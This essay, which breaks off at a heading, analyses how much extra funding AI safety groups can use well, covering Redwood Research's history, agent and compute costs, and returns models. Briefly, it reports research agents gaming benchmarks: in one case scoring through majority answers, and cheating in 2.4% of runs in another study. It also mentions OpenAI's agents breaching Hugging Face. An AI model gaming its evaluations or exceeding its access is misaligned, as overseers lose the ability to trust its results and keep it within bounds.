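The staff numbers come mainly from the podcast. The tax filing for 2022, summarised in Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, lists 38 employees, a figure that probably includes people who worked there for only part of the year and staff who did no research. Redwood also ran Constellation, a large shared office in Berkeley. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous critique by outsiders, estimates that a third of the roughly $21 million Redwood had received in grants went to the office. It also says the research team peaked at 15 people, or 20 with interns.

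Redwood changed research directions faster than it could build teams around them. It first tried to train a language model never to describe an injury when continuing a story, and fell well short. It then moved much of its staff to interpretability and, in late 2022, brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary research programme on the subject. During a week's break in the programme, Shlegeris concluded that this kind of interpretability probably wasn't worth much effort.

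Many of the staff then left. Some wanted to continue with interpretability, others had worked on the failing first project, and in some cases Shlegeris wanted them to go. After finishing their first paper on AI control, he and Greenblatt also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies. When employees asked about job security, Redwood could not honestly say their jobs were secure, which made it harder to keep or hire people.

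The first control paper took an average of two or three people about four months. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months, during which people joined and left, and several of them were inexperienced. Greenblatt thinks projects often go faster when a few people take full responsibility. But Shlegeris attributes much of the first paper's speed to luck in finding an experimental setting that was easy to study, so the comparison is weak evidence that small teams are better.

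The anonymous critique attributes Redwood's trouble partly to a lack of senior machine learning researchers, who might have spotted weak projects before the group hired for them. Shlegeris's main lesson is that an organization should work out what it wants to do, and what its leaders are good at, before hiring many people. He also believes a larger staff would have worked much better if either Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, both experienced researchers, had accepted a job. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now. None of these people thinks more money would have saved the 2022 plan.

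The expansion had some lasting benefits. In December 2021 Redwood taught machine learning to about 40 people at a three-week bootcamp. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of them now work on AI safety, though he accepts that many would have entered the field anyway. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, found the bootcamp useful.

Redwood's finances shrank more slowly than its staff. Open Philanthropy had followed its 2021 support with a grant of $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. In 2024 Redwood took in $22,100 and spent $2.9 million, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. It had assets of $6.6 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. Its spending had fallen 77% since 2022. If a third of the 2022 budget went to the office, and the office was no longer in Redwood's accounts by 2024, spending on everything else fell by about two-thirds.

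Redwood's funding has since returned on a much larger scale. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Redwood was running on Coefficient's $36 million grant and had helped investigate a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient's latest recommendation is for more than $70 million over two years. That averages at least $35 million a year, 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. At $250,000 per person, $35 million would pay for 140 people for a year, although Redwood may put much of the money into compute and higher salaries. Redwood now has an established research direction, which it lacked in 2021. But in mid-2025 it had only 12 full-time employees, and Shlegeris wasn't confident enough in the case for joining Redwood to try to recruit the Anthropic staff he most wanted.

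## Compute and paid AI work

A shortage of compute usually adds to a safety group's room for more funding, because it is mostly a shortage of money. A group can usually get more compute the same day by renting chips or buying tokens, while it can search for a year without finding the senior researcher it needs.

Compute can still limit growth. Suppliers sometimes ration it, some experiments need a model that only its developer can provide, and a group may have no staff free to run the experiments it could afford.

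### Compute allowances

MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 cohort $12,000 of compute and a $15,000 stipend. It roughly doubled the monthly compute allowance for autumn, then doubled the maximum again in winter 2027 for fellows on technical tracks. The table counts 12 weeks as three months, as MATS does in its $19,200 figure for the winter stipend.

| Cohort | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute for the whole programme |
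|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | about $20,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | up to $24,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to $48,000 |

MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer, so their compute would have cost about $1.4 million. If a cohort of the same size were entirely technical and every fellow spent the winter maximum, compute would cost about $5.8 million. MATS could therefore spend up to $4.3 million more per cohort without finding more mentors. The real increase will be smaller, because some fellows do policy work and others won't reach the maximum.

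Fellows who stay for the extension get $8,000 a month for compute, slightly more than the $7,680 MATS arranges for their stipend and housing. Anthropic's safety fellowship provides roughly $60,000 of compute over four months, according to the grants site Granted AI, or about $15,000 a month, which is close to the MATS maximum.

An EA Forum post, *At what level of compute spending*, asks what kind of discovery is worth $50,000 of compute, when smaller amounts could save a life through a GiveWell top charity. For a funder already committed to AI safety, staff costs are a closer comparison. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $50,000 of compute has to add about as much as a fifth of a researcher's year. Many experiments could plausibly do that, but the post's call for more accountability is justified, because it is very easy to spend money on compute without learning anything.

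### When money isn't enough

Rationing can mean a usage limit or a higher price. The newsletter FutureParty reports that Anthropic limited customers' use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and that the cost of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled. A group that pays double for chips can still spend its whole budget but runs half as many experiments, much as governments got less road for their money during investment booms.

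In an EA Forum post, tylermjohn suggests *Just Compute*, a small nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and give academics and other nonprofits access to them. It could spend an enormous amount with few staff. But researchers using the chips would still have to think of good experiments and find time to run them, so the limit on how much money could be absorbed would largely shift from the nonprofit to its users.

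Outside organizations cannot run some experiments, however much funding they have. Anthropic had one of its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 5, try to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. A well-funded nonprofit may have been able to afford the computing, but only Anthropic had the unfinished model. AI companies can also use their new models before outsiders can, which Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, sees as a possible competitive advantage in research.

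Compute is at least easy to redirect when one use becomes impossible, and a group can do this much faster than it can reassign an idle interpretability researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted its Astra model to more secure computing environments in August, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the decline.

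### What it would cost to work like OpenAI

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little human help, give research groups a new way to spend large sums. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

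Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. The table applies several levels of use to the 20-person group from the earlier examples, which costs $5 million a year and is assumed to spend almost nothing on agents now.

| Level of use | Per working day | Per person per year | Added cost for 20 people | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $3.0M | $8.0M |
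| MATS winter maximum, technical | about $770 | $192,000 | $3.8M | $8.8M |
| OpenAI median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $12.0M | $17.0M |
| OpenAI 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.75M | $35.0M | $40.0M |

The MATS allowance also has to cover chips, which leaves less for agents. At the high end, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports AI use of up to $23,000 a day. One person working at that rate for a working year would use $5.75 million of AI, more than the group's original budget.

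In the earlier example, this group could spend only about an extra $2 million well in the next year because it had too few supervisors. Agents would let it spend $12 million more without hiring anyone. Coefficient's latest recommendation for Redwood could pay for 140 people, but only 41 if each of them also used $600,000 of AI a year.

Copying OpenAI would probably be a mistake, though. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its researchers can sensibly start a run that has only a small chance of helping, while a nonprofit has to consider whether the result is worth the full price. Virtualization Review (2026) quotes an earlier study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which warns that OpenAI's usage is "not representative of the typical organization today", partly because extra use costs its staff so little.

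For $12 million, the group could in principle employ 48 more people. Agents would have to raise its output 3.4-fold to match 68 equally productive people. That is a demanding standard, because the group's five seniors could never supervise so many, and the realistic alternative is whatever else the funder could support. Still, there is little evidence of a gain that large. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because of help from AI. That estimate is only loosely comparable, since a company's progress also depends on its chips and METR's figure isn't tied to any level of spending per researcher.

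OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that held for the 20-person group, 12 people with agents would do as well as 20 without. Losing eight people would save $2 million a year, while agents for the other 12 would cost $7.2 million at October's median use or $1.8 million at August's. The trade would therefore lose money at October's level of use unless each employee cost at least $900,000 a year, but it might just pay for itself at August's level if the benefit were the same. The survey was hypothetical, and OpenAI's teams do different work, but it gives some reason to expect the first few hundred dollars a day spent on agents for each person to be worth much more than the next two thousand.

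If token prices halved and use stayed the same, the $12 million would become $6 million. But people use more of something that becomes cheaper and more capable, so the savings may go into extra runs. OpenAI's median use quadrupled in about two months, so a nonprofit that had budgeted for August's level would have had a quarter of the money it needed to keep up in October.

### How much agents finish alone

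Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so some of the increase may reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

The averages cover tasks with very different results. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). In its September post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

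Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks to an AI agent with a 46% success rate. On average, the successes save 13.8 hours of work. If the researcher can check each result in half an hour, checking all ten takes five hours, for a net saving of 8.8 hours. If each check takes an hour and a half, checking takes 15 hours, for a net loss of 1.2 hours. The agent's value therefore depends heavily on how quickly its user can check the results.

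Epoch AI's evidence may be a better guide for a research nonprofit than OpenAI's. Epoch AI tested agents on realistic, open-ended tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by their usual standards. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises the October finding that frontier models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, which prevented full automation.

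Agents do best when they can measure their progress with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

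The result did not transfer well to a larger system. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas with Anthropic's production training, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks measure. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, or at most $960 per problem, excluding the cost of chips. Eight hours from one of the study's human researchers, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

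Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise around 150 methods while each human submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' methods still worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass the tests.

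These low costs make it harder to see how a small group could spend $12 million a year on agents. One researcher would need 33 projects like the $18,000 weak-to-strong experiment to spend $600,000, and the whole group would need almost 670. For each project, someone would have to choose the problem, build a trustworthy test and check for cheating. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent discovered that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, so it could score well without solving the research problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

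### Senior judgement

Many of the employers Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 expected this kind of shift. They found that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Seniors noticed and corrected badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted it and built software that someone later had to rewrite. Most of the technical organizations also expected connectors, the people who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years.

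A large batch of AI output can require a lot of checking. For example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Many of the results had formal versions, which a computer can check. A safety paper arguing that a model is unlikely to deceive its users usually has no formal version, so an experienced person has to read it.

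Newer evidence casts some doubt on the claim that agents need senior people to direct them. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each started from a different assigned direction. Chen and colleagues later gave 30 runs an idea from an experienced researcher and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and had agents survey the literature first, which may explain why the results differed. When a score measures progress on a problem well, a senior researcher's hunch about methods may already add little. But people chose the problems and benchmarks in both studies, so neither tested whether agents could choose them.

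Even people's advantage in choosing ideas may not last. In the November report, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

For now, agents can increase both the amount of money a group can use and the amount it can't use well when it is short of senior researchers. In the earlier example, a senior and three juniors cost $1 million a year. If each of the four could also use $600,000 of AI well, the team would cost $3.4 million a year, so failing to hire one senior would leave more than three times as much money without a good use.

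Agents may also change how many juniors a senior can supervise. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Because agents were good at this work, attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Suppose a senior has 20 hours a week to supervise juniors who need five hours each, which is enough for four juniors. If agents answered enough questions to cut that to four hours each, the senior could guide five. But if juniors used agents to produce so much more code and analysis that reviewing it took ten hours each, the senior could guide only two.

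## Why returns can fall steeply in one organization while the cause stays neglected

A cause can deserve far more money than it gets even though some of its best groups can't use much more. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Good safety work needs money and complementary inputs, such as senior researchers' time and competent managers.
2. Over a year or so, a group can add very little to those inputs, however much money it has.
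3. As its budget grows, therefore, each extra dollar has less senior time to work with and does less good than the one before.
4. Neglectedness compares the whole field's spending with the size of the problem. It doesn't measure how much any one group has.
5. A neglected cause can therefore contain groups with little room for more funding.

The EA Forum's topic page *Diminishing returns* defines the term on the condition that every other input stays constant. If the number of senior staff grows along with the budget, the argument from diminishing returns gives no reason to expect lower returns.

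The conclusion also assumes that existing funding has already brought the group fairly close to the funding bar, which the list leaves out. Otherwise, returns can fall steeply and still leave room for more funding. If a group's next dollar does ten times as much good as the bar requires, that value could fall by three-quarters and still be well above the bar. The assumption is likely to hold if a large funder chooses the group's budget, but much less likely if no large funder has looked at the group.

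### Ten million dollars for one group or for twenty

Suppose a field has 20 identical groups, each with five senior researchers and a budget of $5 million. Let M be a group's budget relative to today, so that M is 1 now and 2 at $10 million. As long as its senior staff stay the same, the group produces

**output = 2M / (1 + M)**

Output is 1 at today's budget and approaches 2 as the budget grows, so money alone can at most double what five senior researchers produce.

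The slope of this curve, 2/(1 + M)², is the rate at which the next dollar adds output. Today that rate is 2/4, or 0.5, per $5 million.

If a donor gives one group $10 million, its budget triples and its output rises from 1 to 6/4, or 1.5. That is an average gain of 0.25 per $5 million, half the rate of the first extra dollar. At M = 3 the slope is 2/16, or 0.125, so the last dollar of the gift adds a quarter as much output as the first.

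If the donor instead gives each of the 20 groups $500,000, each group's M rises to 1.1 and its output rises to 2.2/2.1, or 1.048. Together the groups gain 0.952, nearly twice what the single group gained. That is 0.476 per $5 million, or 95% of the rate for the first extra dollar.

People who model whole causes often assume *logarithmic* returns, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Open Philanthropy used this as its default for grantmaking. Under this assumption, halving the funding bar doubles the amount that funders can spend above it. If the field's budget grows from $100 million to $110 million, the extra $10 million does ln(1.1)/0.1, or 95%, as much good per dollar as the first extra dollar, which matches the even spread.

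Returns inside one group can fall steeply even without an unusually harsh curve. If they were logarithmic, the $10 million would still do only 55% as much per dollar as the first extra dollar. The main difference is that the gift triples one group's budget but raises the field's by only 10%. If the money is spread evenly across the field, the next dollar is worth about 9% less than before, which would be very hard to notice in a field that can't measure its output. That may help explain why Michael Dickens, whose 2016 argument the topic page mentions, detected no diminishing returns in work on existential risk.

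Suppose the funding bar is half of what the first extra dollar achieves today. Each group then has room for about $4.1 million, and the field has room for $83 million. The $10 million gift to one group meets the bar on average, but the last $5.9 million falls below it.

The example assumes that all the groups are equally good, but real groups differ. If one group were twice as productive as each of the others at every budget, giving it all $10 million would do as much good as an even spread. The best plan would be to give it about $4.5 million and divide the rest among the others. A donor who is confident that a group is exceptional can therefore justify giving it much more, but should still give some money to the others.

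Sempere (2026) argues in *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits* that small nonprofits should usually accept a lower return per dollar in order to grow, because the best small opportunities are limited and growth does more good in total. This argument holds once donors have used up the better opportunities. In the example, a group should welcome an extra $10 million because it would raise the group's output by half, but the donor should first check whether the other 19 groups are as well funded.

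### How easily money can replace senior staff

The example assumes that money is a fairly poor substitute for senior researchers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. For an elasticity σ, the general version is

**output = (½M^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

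At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of M. The table shows how much good the $10 million does per dollar, compared with the first extra dollar, which does the same amount of good in every row.

| Elasticity | All to one group, average | All to one group, last dollar | Spread over 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 98% |
| 2 | 87% | 79% | 99% |

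The elasticity greatly affects how steeply returns fall in one group, but it hardly changes the result for the whole field. At an elasticity of 2, overfunding a single group is a minor mistake.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safety groups. The nearest estimates come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which used data on compute and researchers at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, compute could easily replace researchers, but the elasticity fell to about zero when the model allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The first estimate is above the highest value in the table and the second is below the lowest. Four companies are too few to settle which model is right.

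AI progress could change the result in two ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into tasks that complement one another, and distinguishes AI getting more efficient from AI becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. In the example, let S be senior staff relative to today, so that output is 2MS/(M + S). If AI halved all costs for the group that has received the $10 million, that would be like doubling its budget, and output would rise by only 14%. If AI instead doubled the work that the group's five senior researchers could handle, output would rise by 60%.

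### Evidence from university research

University laboratories offer a partial test, because each usually has one leader, however large it grows. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) uses data from 398 leaders of British biology groups, which averaged 7.3 people including the leader. It estimates that a group twice as large published only about 48% more papers.

But Cook and colleagues also found that the number of papers rose roughly linearly with group size. A group published about ten papers over five years, plus 1.9 for every member besides the leader. The tenth member therefore added about as many papers as the fifth, and larger groups had fewer papers per person because the leader's contribution was averaged over more people.

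This is evidence against a steep fall in marginal value, but there are reasons to discount it. Better leaders probably attract more people, which would hide some of the decline. The study also counted papers, and the journals' standing and the number of citations hardly rose with group size. Most importantly, these groups took years to reach their size. The study suggests that a laboratory can grow a good deal at its own pace without extra members becoming less useful, but it doesn't test what happens when a budget triples in one year.

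In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) looked at money instead of people. They compared Canadian researchers' grants with their publications and fitted curves of the form aF^b, where F is funding and a value of b below 1 means diminishing returns. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and evolution, and 0.84 in chemistry. At b = 0.40, the last dollar of a tripled grant adds 52% as many papers as the first extra dollar. At b = 0.84, it adds 84% as many. Both declines are smaller than the drop to 25% in the example.

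Fortin and Currie also followed the same researchers over time and found that those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more. This comparison is the closest to a sudden gift, and the result is worse than the example predicts. Still, funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure, so luck and ability could easily have hidden a modest benefit.

These results support diminishing returns but not any particular curve. The example is probably too pessimistic for a group with several years to adjust. It may be about right, or even too optimistic, for one that has to spend the money immediately.

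### Hiring senior researchers with the money

A group with $10 million can offer higher salaries, but it can't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers available to hire. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, an early article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that higher salaries wouldn't help AI safety significantly, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. The shortage of interested people has largely disappeared since then, but senior researchers still need years of experience.

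A higher salary can attract an experienced person, and the value of the move depends on where they come from. Suppose the group in the example hires ten senior researchers from outside the field. It now has three times the money and senior staff, so its output triples. The gift has added 2 to output, four times as much as when the number of senior staff was fixed.

If the funded group hires all ten senior researchers from the other 19 groups, its output still triples, but those groups lose ten of their 95 and their combined output falls by 1.06. The field gains 0.94, less than half the gain the donor sees at the funded group. That is almost as good as the even spread, because the researchers have moved to where the money is. But the calculation assumes that they are fully productive immediately and that the juniors they leave behind lose no more output than the formula implies.

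Competition for the same people also raises their pay. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* found that American government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, because most of the money went to salaries and the supply of scientists grew little in response. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30 to 50%. Higher pay eventually attracts more people, so the problem is worst when funding rises quickly.

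A rapid increase in funding can cause problems across a whole field. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, then stayed roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argue in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the surge and the slowdown after it created substantial adjustment problems in the market for research. They recommended smoother growth, with bridge funding to protect research from sudden changes. An AI safety funder that plans to triple many groups at once should expect each group to find senior hiring much harder than it would if it were growing alone.

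A large gift also raises how much a group would give up for a good hire. In the example, the group would give up about $700,000 of its current budget to gain a sixth senior researcher whose salary someone else paid. After receiving the $10 million, it would give up $5 million.

### Founding new groups

If existing groups can't grow quickly, donors can pay for new ones. Two new groups with five senior researchers each would cost the same $10 million and add 2 to the field's output, four times what the money adds at one existing group. The field can therefore still have room for more funding when that group doesn't. But the founders and the ten senior researchers are hard to find, and if they come from existing groups, the losses are the same as before.

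The laboratory results somewhat support having more groups. Cook and colleagues estimate that a leader accounts for as many papers as about five other members. They therefore recommend funding more leaders with small groups, unless a leader costs more than about five times as much as another member. They accept that recruiting more leaders would probably lower the average leader's quality, a serious problem in a field where experienced leaders are already scarce.

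Having more groups also gives a field more chances at an exceptional result. Fortin and Currie compared a researcher who had twice the average grant with two randomly chosen researchers who each had an average one. The richer researcher's best article received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best article from the pair. If most of the value in AI safety comes from a few results that nobody can predict, this is a good reason not to give all the money to one team.

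Some of the evidence for small grants is weaker than it looks. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, found that the smallest Japanese life-science grants, below 5 million yen a year, produced the most new research topics per yen. But they credited each grant with everything its holder published over the next six years, including work funded from other sources. A small grant to a productive scientist would score well on this measure even if it had no effect on the scientist's research.

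Small groups also can't do some kinds of work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) lists critical mass and shared facilities among the arguments for concentrated funding. An AI safety group that needs its own engineers and secure computing may do very little with a tenth of the money.

### When a large grant raises returns

In a very small group, the next dollar can do more than the last one. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that the fifth employee can easily add more than the fourth, because staff can specialise and fixed costs are spread over more work. Its example is Giving What We Can, which had five staff, roughly doubled its pledges in 2014 and was spending less per new member. This is suggestive but doesn't show that the extra staff caused the improvement, since costs per member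 would also fall if the cause became more popular for other reasons. The general point still holds, because a founder who spends half the week on payroll and visas may do much more research after one operations hire.

Larger groups can benefit too when they know about the money in advance. Suppose a group in the example receives five unexpected gifts of $1 million over the year and spends each on junior staff and compute. Its budget doubles and its output rises by 33%. If a funder had promised the same $5 million a year for several years, the group might have persuaded five senior researchers from outside the field to start a second team. Its output would have doubled, so the increase in output per extra dollar would have been three times as large.

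The promise works only if there are good people to attract. Redwood's leaders had plenty of money and an ambitious hiring plan in 2021, but they lacked a research direction that could occupy a large staff. A funder can reduce this risk by promising the money now and releasing it as the group hires, as Coefficient has done with part of Resolution's grant.

A promise from one donor can also bring in others. Fundraisers for a new building often raise about 30% of the cost from a few large donors before announcing the campaign (Andreoni 2019, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*). If nobody can pay for the whole building, each donor has reason to hold back until the others commit. A new research programme that needs $5 million to be worthwhile has the same problem, and a firm commitment of $2 million from a respected funder may solve it.

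Andreoni also describes a study of more than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. Panels sometimes funded a charity that had scored slightly lower than one they rejected, so the researchers could compare similar applicants with and without a grant. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income well beyond the grant year, and charities with incomes below £1 million showed the strongest signs of attracting other money. The grants usually paid for a distinct new activity, so the result may not apply to a general top-up.

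Long commitments also save senior staff time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours per proposal to the US National Science Foundation. Sempere mentions advice that startup founders should spend about half their time raising money, though he can't remember the source. Even if fundraising takes only a fifth of senior researchers' time, ending it would give them a quarter more time for everything else. In the example, that would raise output by 11%, as much as an extra $1.25 million a year would.

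### Money a group cannot use this year

Dalton and Cotton-Barratt argue that the group needn't spend the whole gift at once, as the example has assumed so far, and that this removes much of the reason to expect a sharp drop in the value of extra money. Suppose the group spends $4 million of its $10 million and keeps $6 million for next year. It then needs to raise less, so its usual donors can give to other good groups instead, and the surplus in effect pays for those groups' work.

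A reader asked them why the donor shouldn't give to the other groups directly, a year earlier. They replied that a gift to the first group would do about as much good as a gift elsewhere even if the group found no way to expand, and more if it did, but that they weren't claiming it was the better choice. A donor who isn't sure how much money a group can use therefore risks less by giving too much than the steep curve suggests.

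This is a strong objection to treating a funding gap as a cliff, and it also shows that the curve in the example overstates the loss when a group can save. How much of the loss it removes depends on what happens to the other donors' money. The value of a surplus dollar, compared with a dollar spent at the funding bar, is

**value = k × [r × b + (1 − r) × w]**

Here r is the share of the surplus that replaces other donors' gifts, and b is the value of what those donors fund instead. The group spends the rest on its own weaker projects, worth w. Waiting a year multiplies both values by a fraction k.

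Suppose w is 0.3 and k is 0.9. If 90% of the surplus replaces gifts from other donors, and those donors fund equally good work instead, the surplus keeps 84% of its value. If only 20% replaces other gifts, it keeps 40%. If 90% replaces other gifts but most of the money this frees sits unused or goes to much weaker work, so that b is 0.2, it keeps only 19%.

The evidence that grants replace other gifts is fairly good for ordinary charities. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. Andreoni attributes about 70% of the fall to the charities doing less fundraising, and reports that in Canada donations fell by close to a full dollar for each dollar of grants. Donors may even have become more willing to give, perhaps because they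 took a grant as a sign of quality.

However, if a charity stops asking for money, its donors may keep it. Andreoni describes an experiment with Salvation Army bell ringers outside a grocery store with two main entrances. When ringers stood at both, donations nearly doubled if they asked people aloud to give. Many people who give when asked evidently don't give otherwise, so when one charity stops asking, another won't necessarily get the money. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt's argument works better for foundations that have already set the money aside for giving.

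Gifts from MacKenzie Scott, a philanthropist who has given away more than $19 billion, provide a different test. She typically makes large gifts that charities can spend whenever they like. For *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 recipients and compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar charities. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the charity's budget the year before.

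Recipients spread the money out over several years, and by mid-2024, charities that had received a gift in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of it. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar charities, and recipients held about twice as many months of reserves. Only 2% of leaders reported a major problem with the gift. Leaders may underreport problems because they hope for another gift, and Scott's team chose charities with stable finances, but the slow spending at least shows that a large gift doesn't have to cause a rush of weak projects.

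The same charities increased their fundraising expenses by 40% over the two years. Half of leaders said raising money had become easier, and only 7% said a funder had told them it was stopping its support because of the gift. If the surplus replaced few other gifts, r was low. The charities may have used the money well later, but it didn't quickly free up money for others in the way Dalton and Cotton-Barratt describe.

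In AI safety, a few large funders pay for most of the work and can ask to see a group's bank balance, so each surplus dollar from a small donor may free almost a dollar of Coefficient's money for other grants. But Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser says its main shortage is grantmakers. If it already has money that its staff have no time to grant, freeing more adds little for now. The surplus would then help mainly by simplifying the group's renewal, which would save a grantmaker some hours.

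The argument is also less useful to Coefficient, the largest funder. If Coefficient gives a group more than it can use, and nobody else was going to fund that group, the surplus mostly reduces Coefficient's own next grant. Paying early costs Coefficient little if the group saves the money, but Coefficient loses the chance to look at the group's work before committing the money.

A research group may not save surplus funding, particularly if its leaders worry that a large bank balance will put off other donors. If it instead spends the surplus on hiring people it can't supervise, it has nothing left to spend later, and returns again fall steeply.

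### What neglectedness still tells a donor

The EA Forum post *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that people sometimes call a cause neglected because it gets less money than it should. Calling a cause neglected in this sense already assumes that it should get more money, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

When the word means only that spending is low for the size of the problem, neglectedness is still informative about the field. If the field has logarithmic returns, the value of its next dollar is proportional to the importance of the problem and how easy it is to make progress, divided by total spending:

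**value of the next dollar ∝ importance × tractability / total spending**

AI safety spending more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s totals. If nothing else had changed, the next dollar in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as in 2025. But more people can now do the work, AI models are more capable, and some of the 2026 total will pay for later years. Still, a funder that relied on the cause's neglectedness when it set its funding bar in 2025 has good reason to revisit that judgement.

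Even at 31%, AI safety could be a much better use of money than most causes if the problem is as large as its funders believe. That would justify spending a grantmaker's time on finding new groups, or paying to train future supervisors, because the field would gain a great deal from more money and more senior people together. In the example, giving $5 million to a new group that brings its own five senior researchers adds 1 to the field's output, while giving it to an existing group adds a third as much.

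The donor can't tell from a cause's neglectedness which of these two gifts they would be making. They also have to know who would supervise the next hire, what the group would do with a surplus and whether its other funders would then give less. Neglectedness can also be misleading in a young field, where extra money may achieve little until there are people able to use it. Coefficient faced this problem when it began funding AI safety in 2015.

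## How funders estimate what an organization can use

Funders have to estimate what an AI safety group would achieve with a different budget, because nobody can observe it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an unusually explicit method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, called *recommenders*, draw a returns curve for each applicant, and software uses the curves to calculate grants.

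### Three numbers for each applicant

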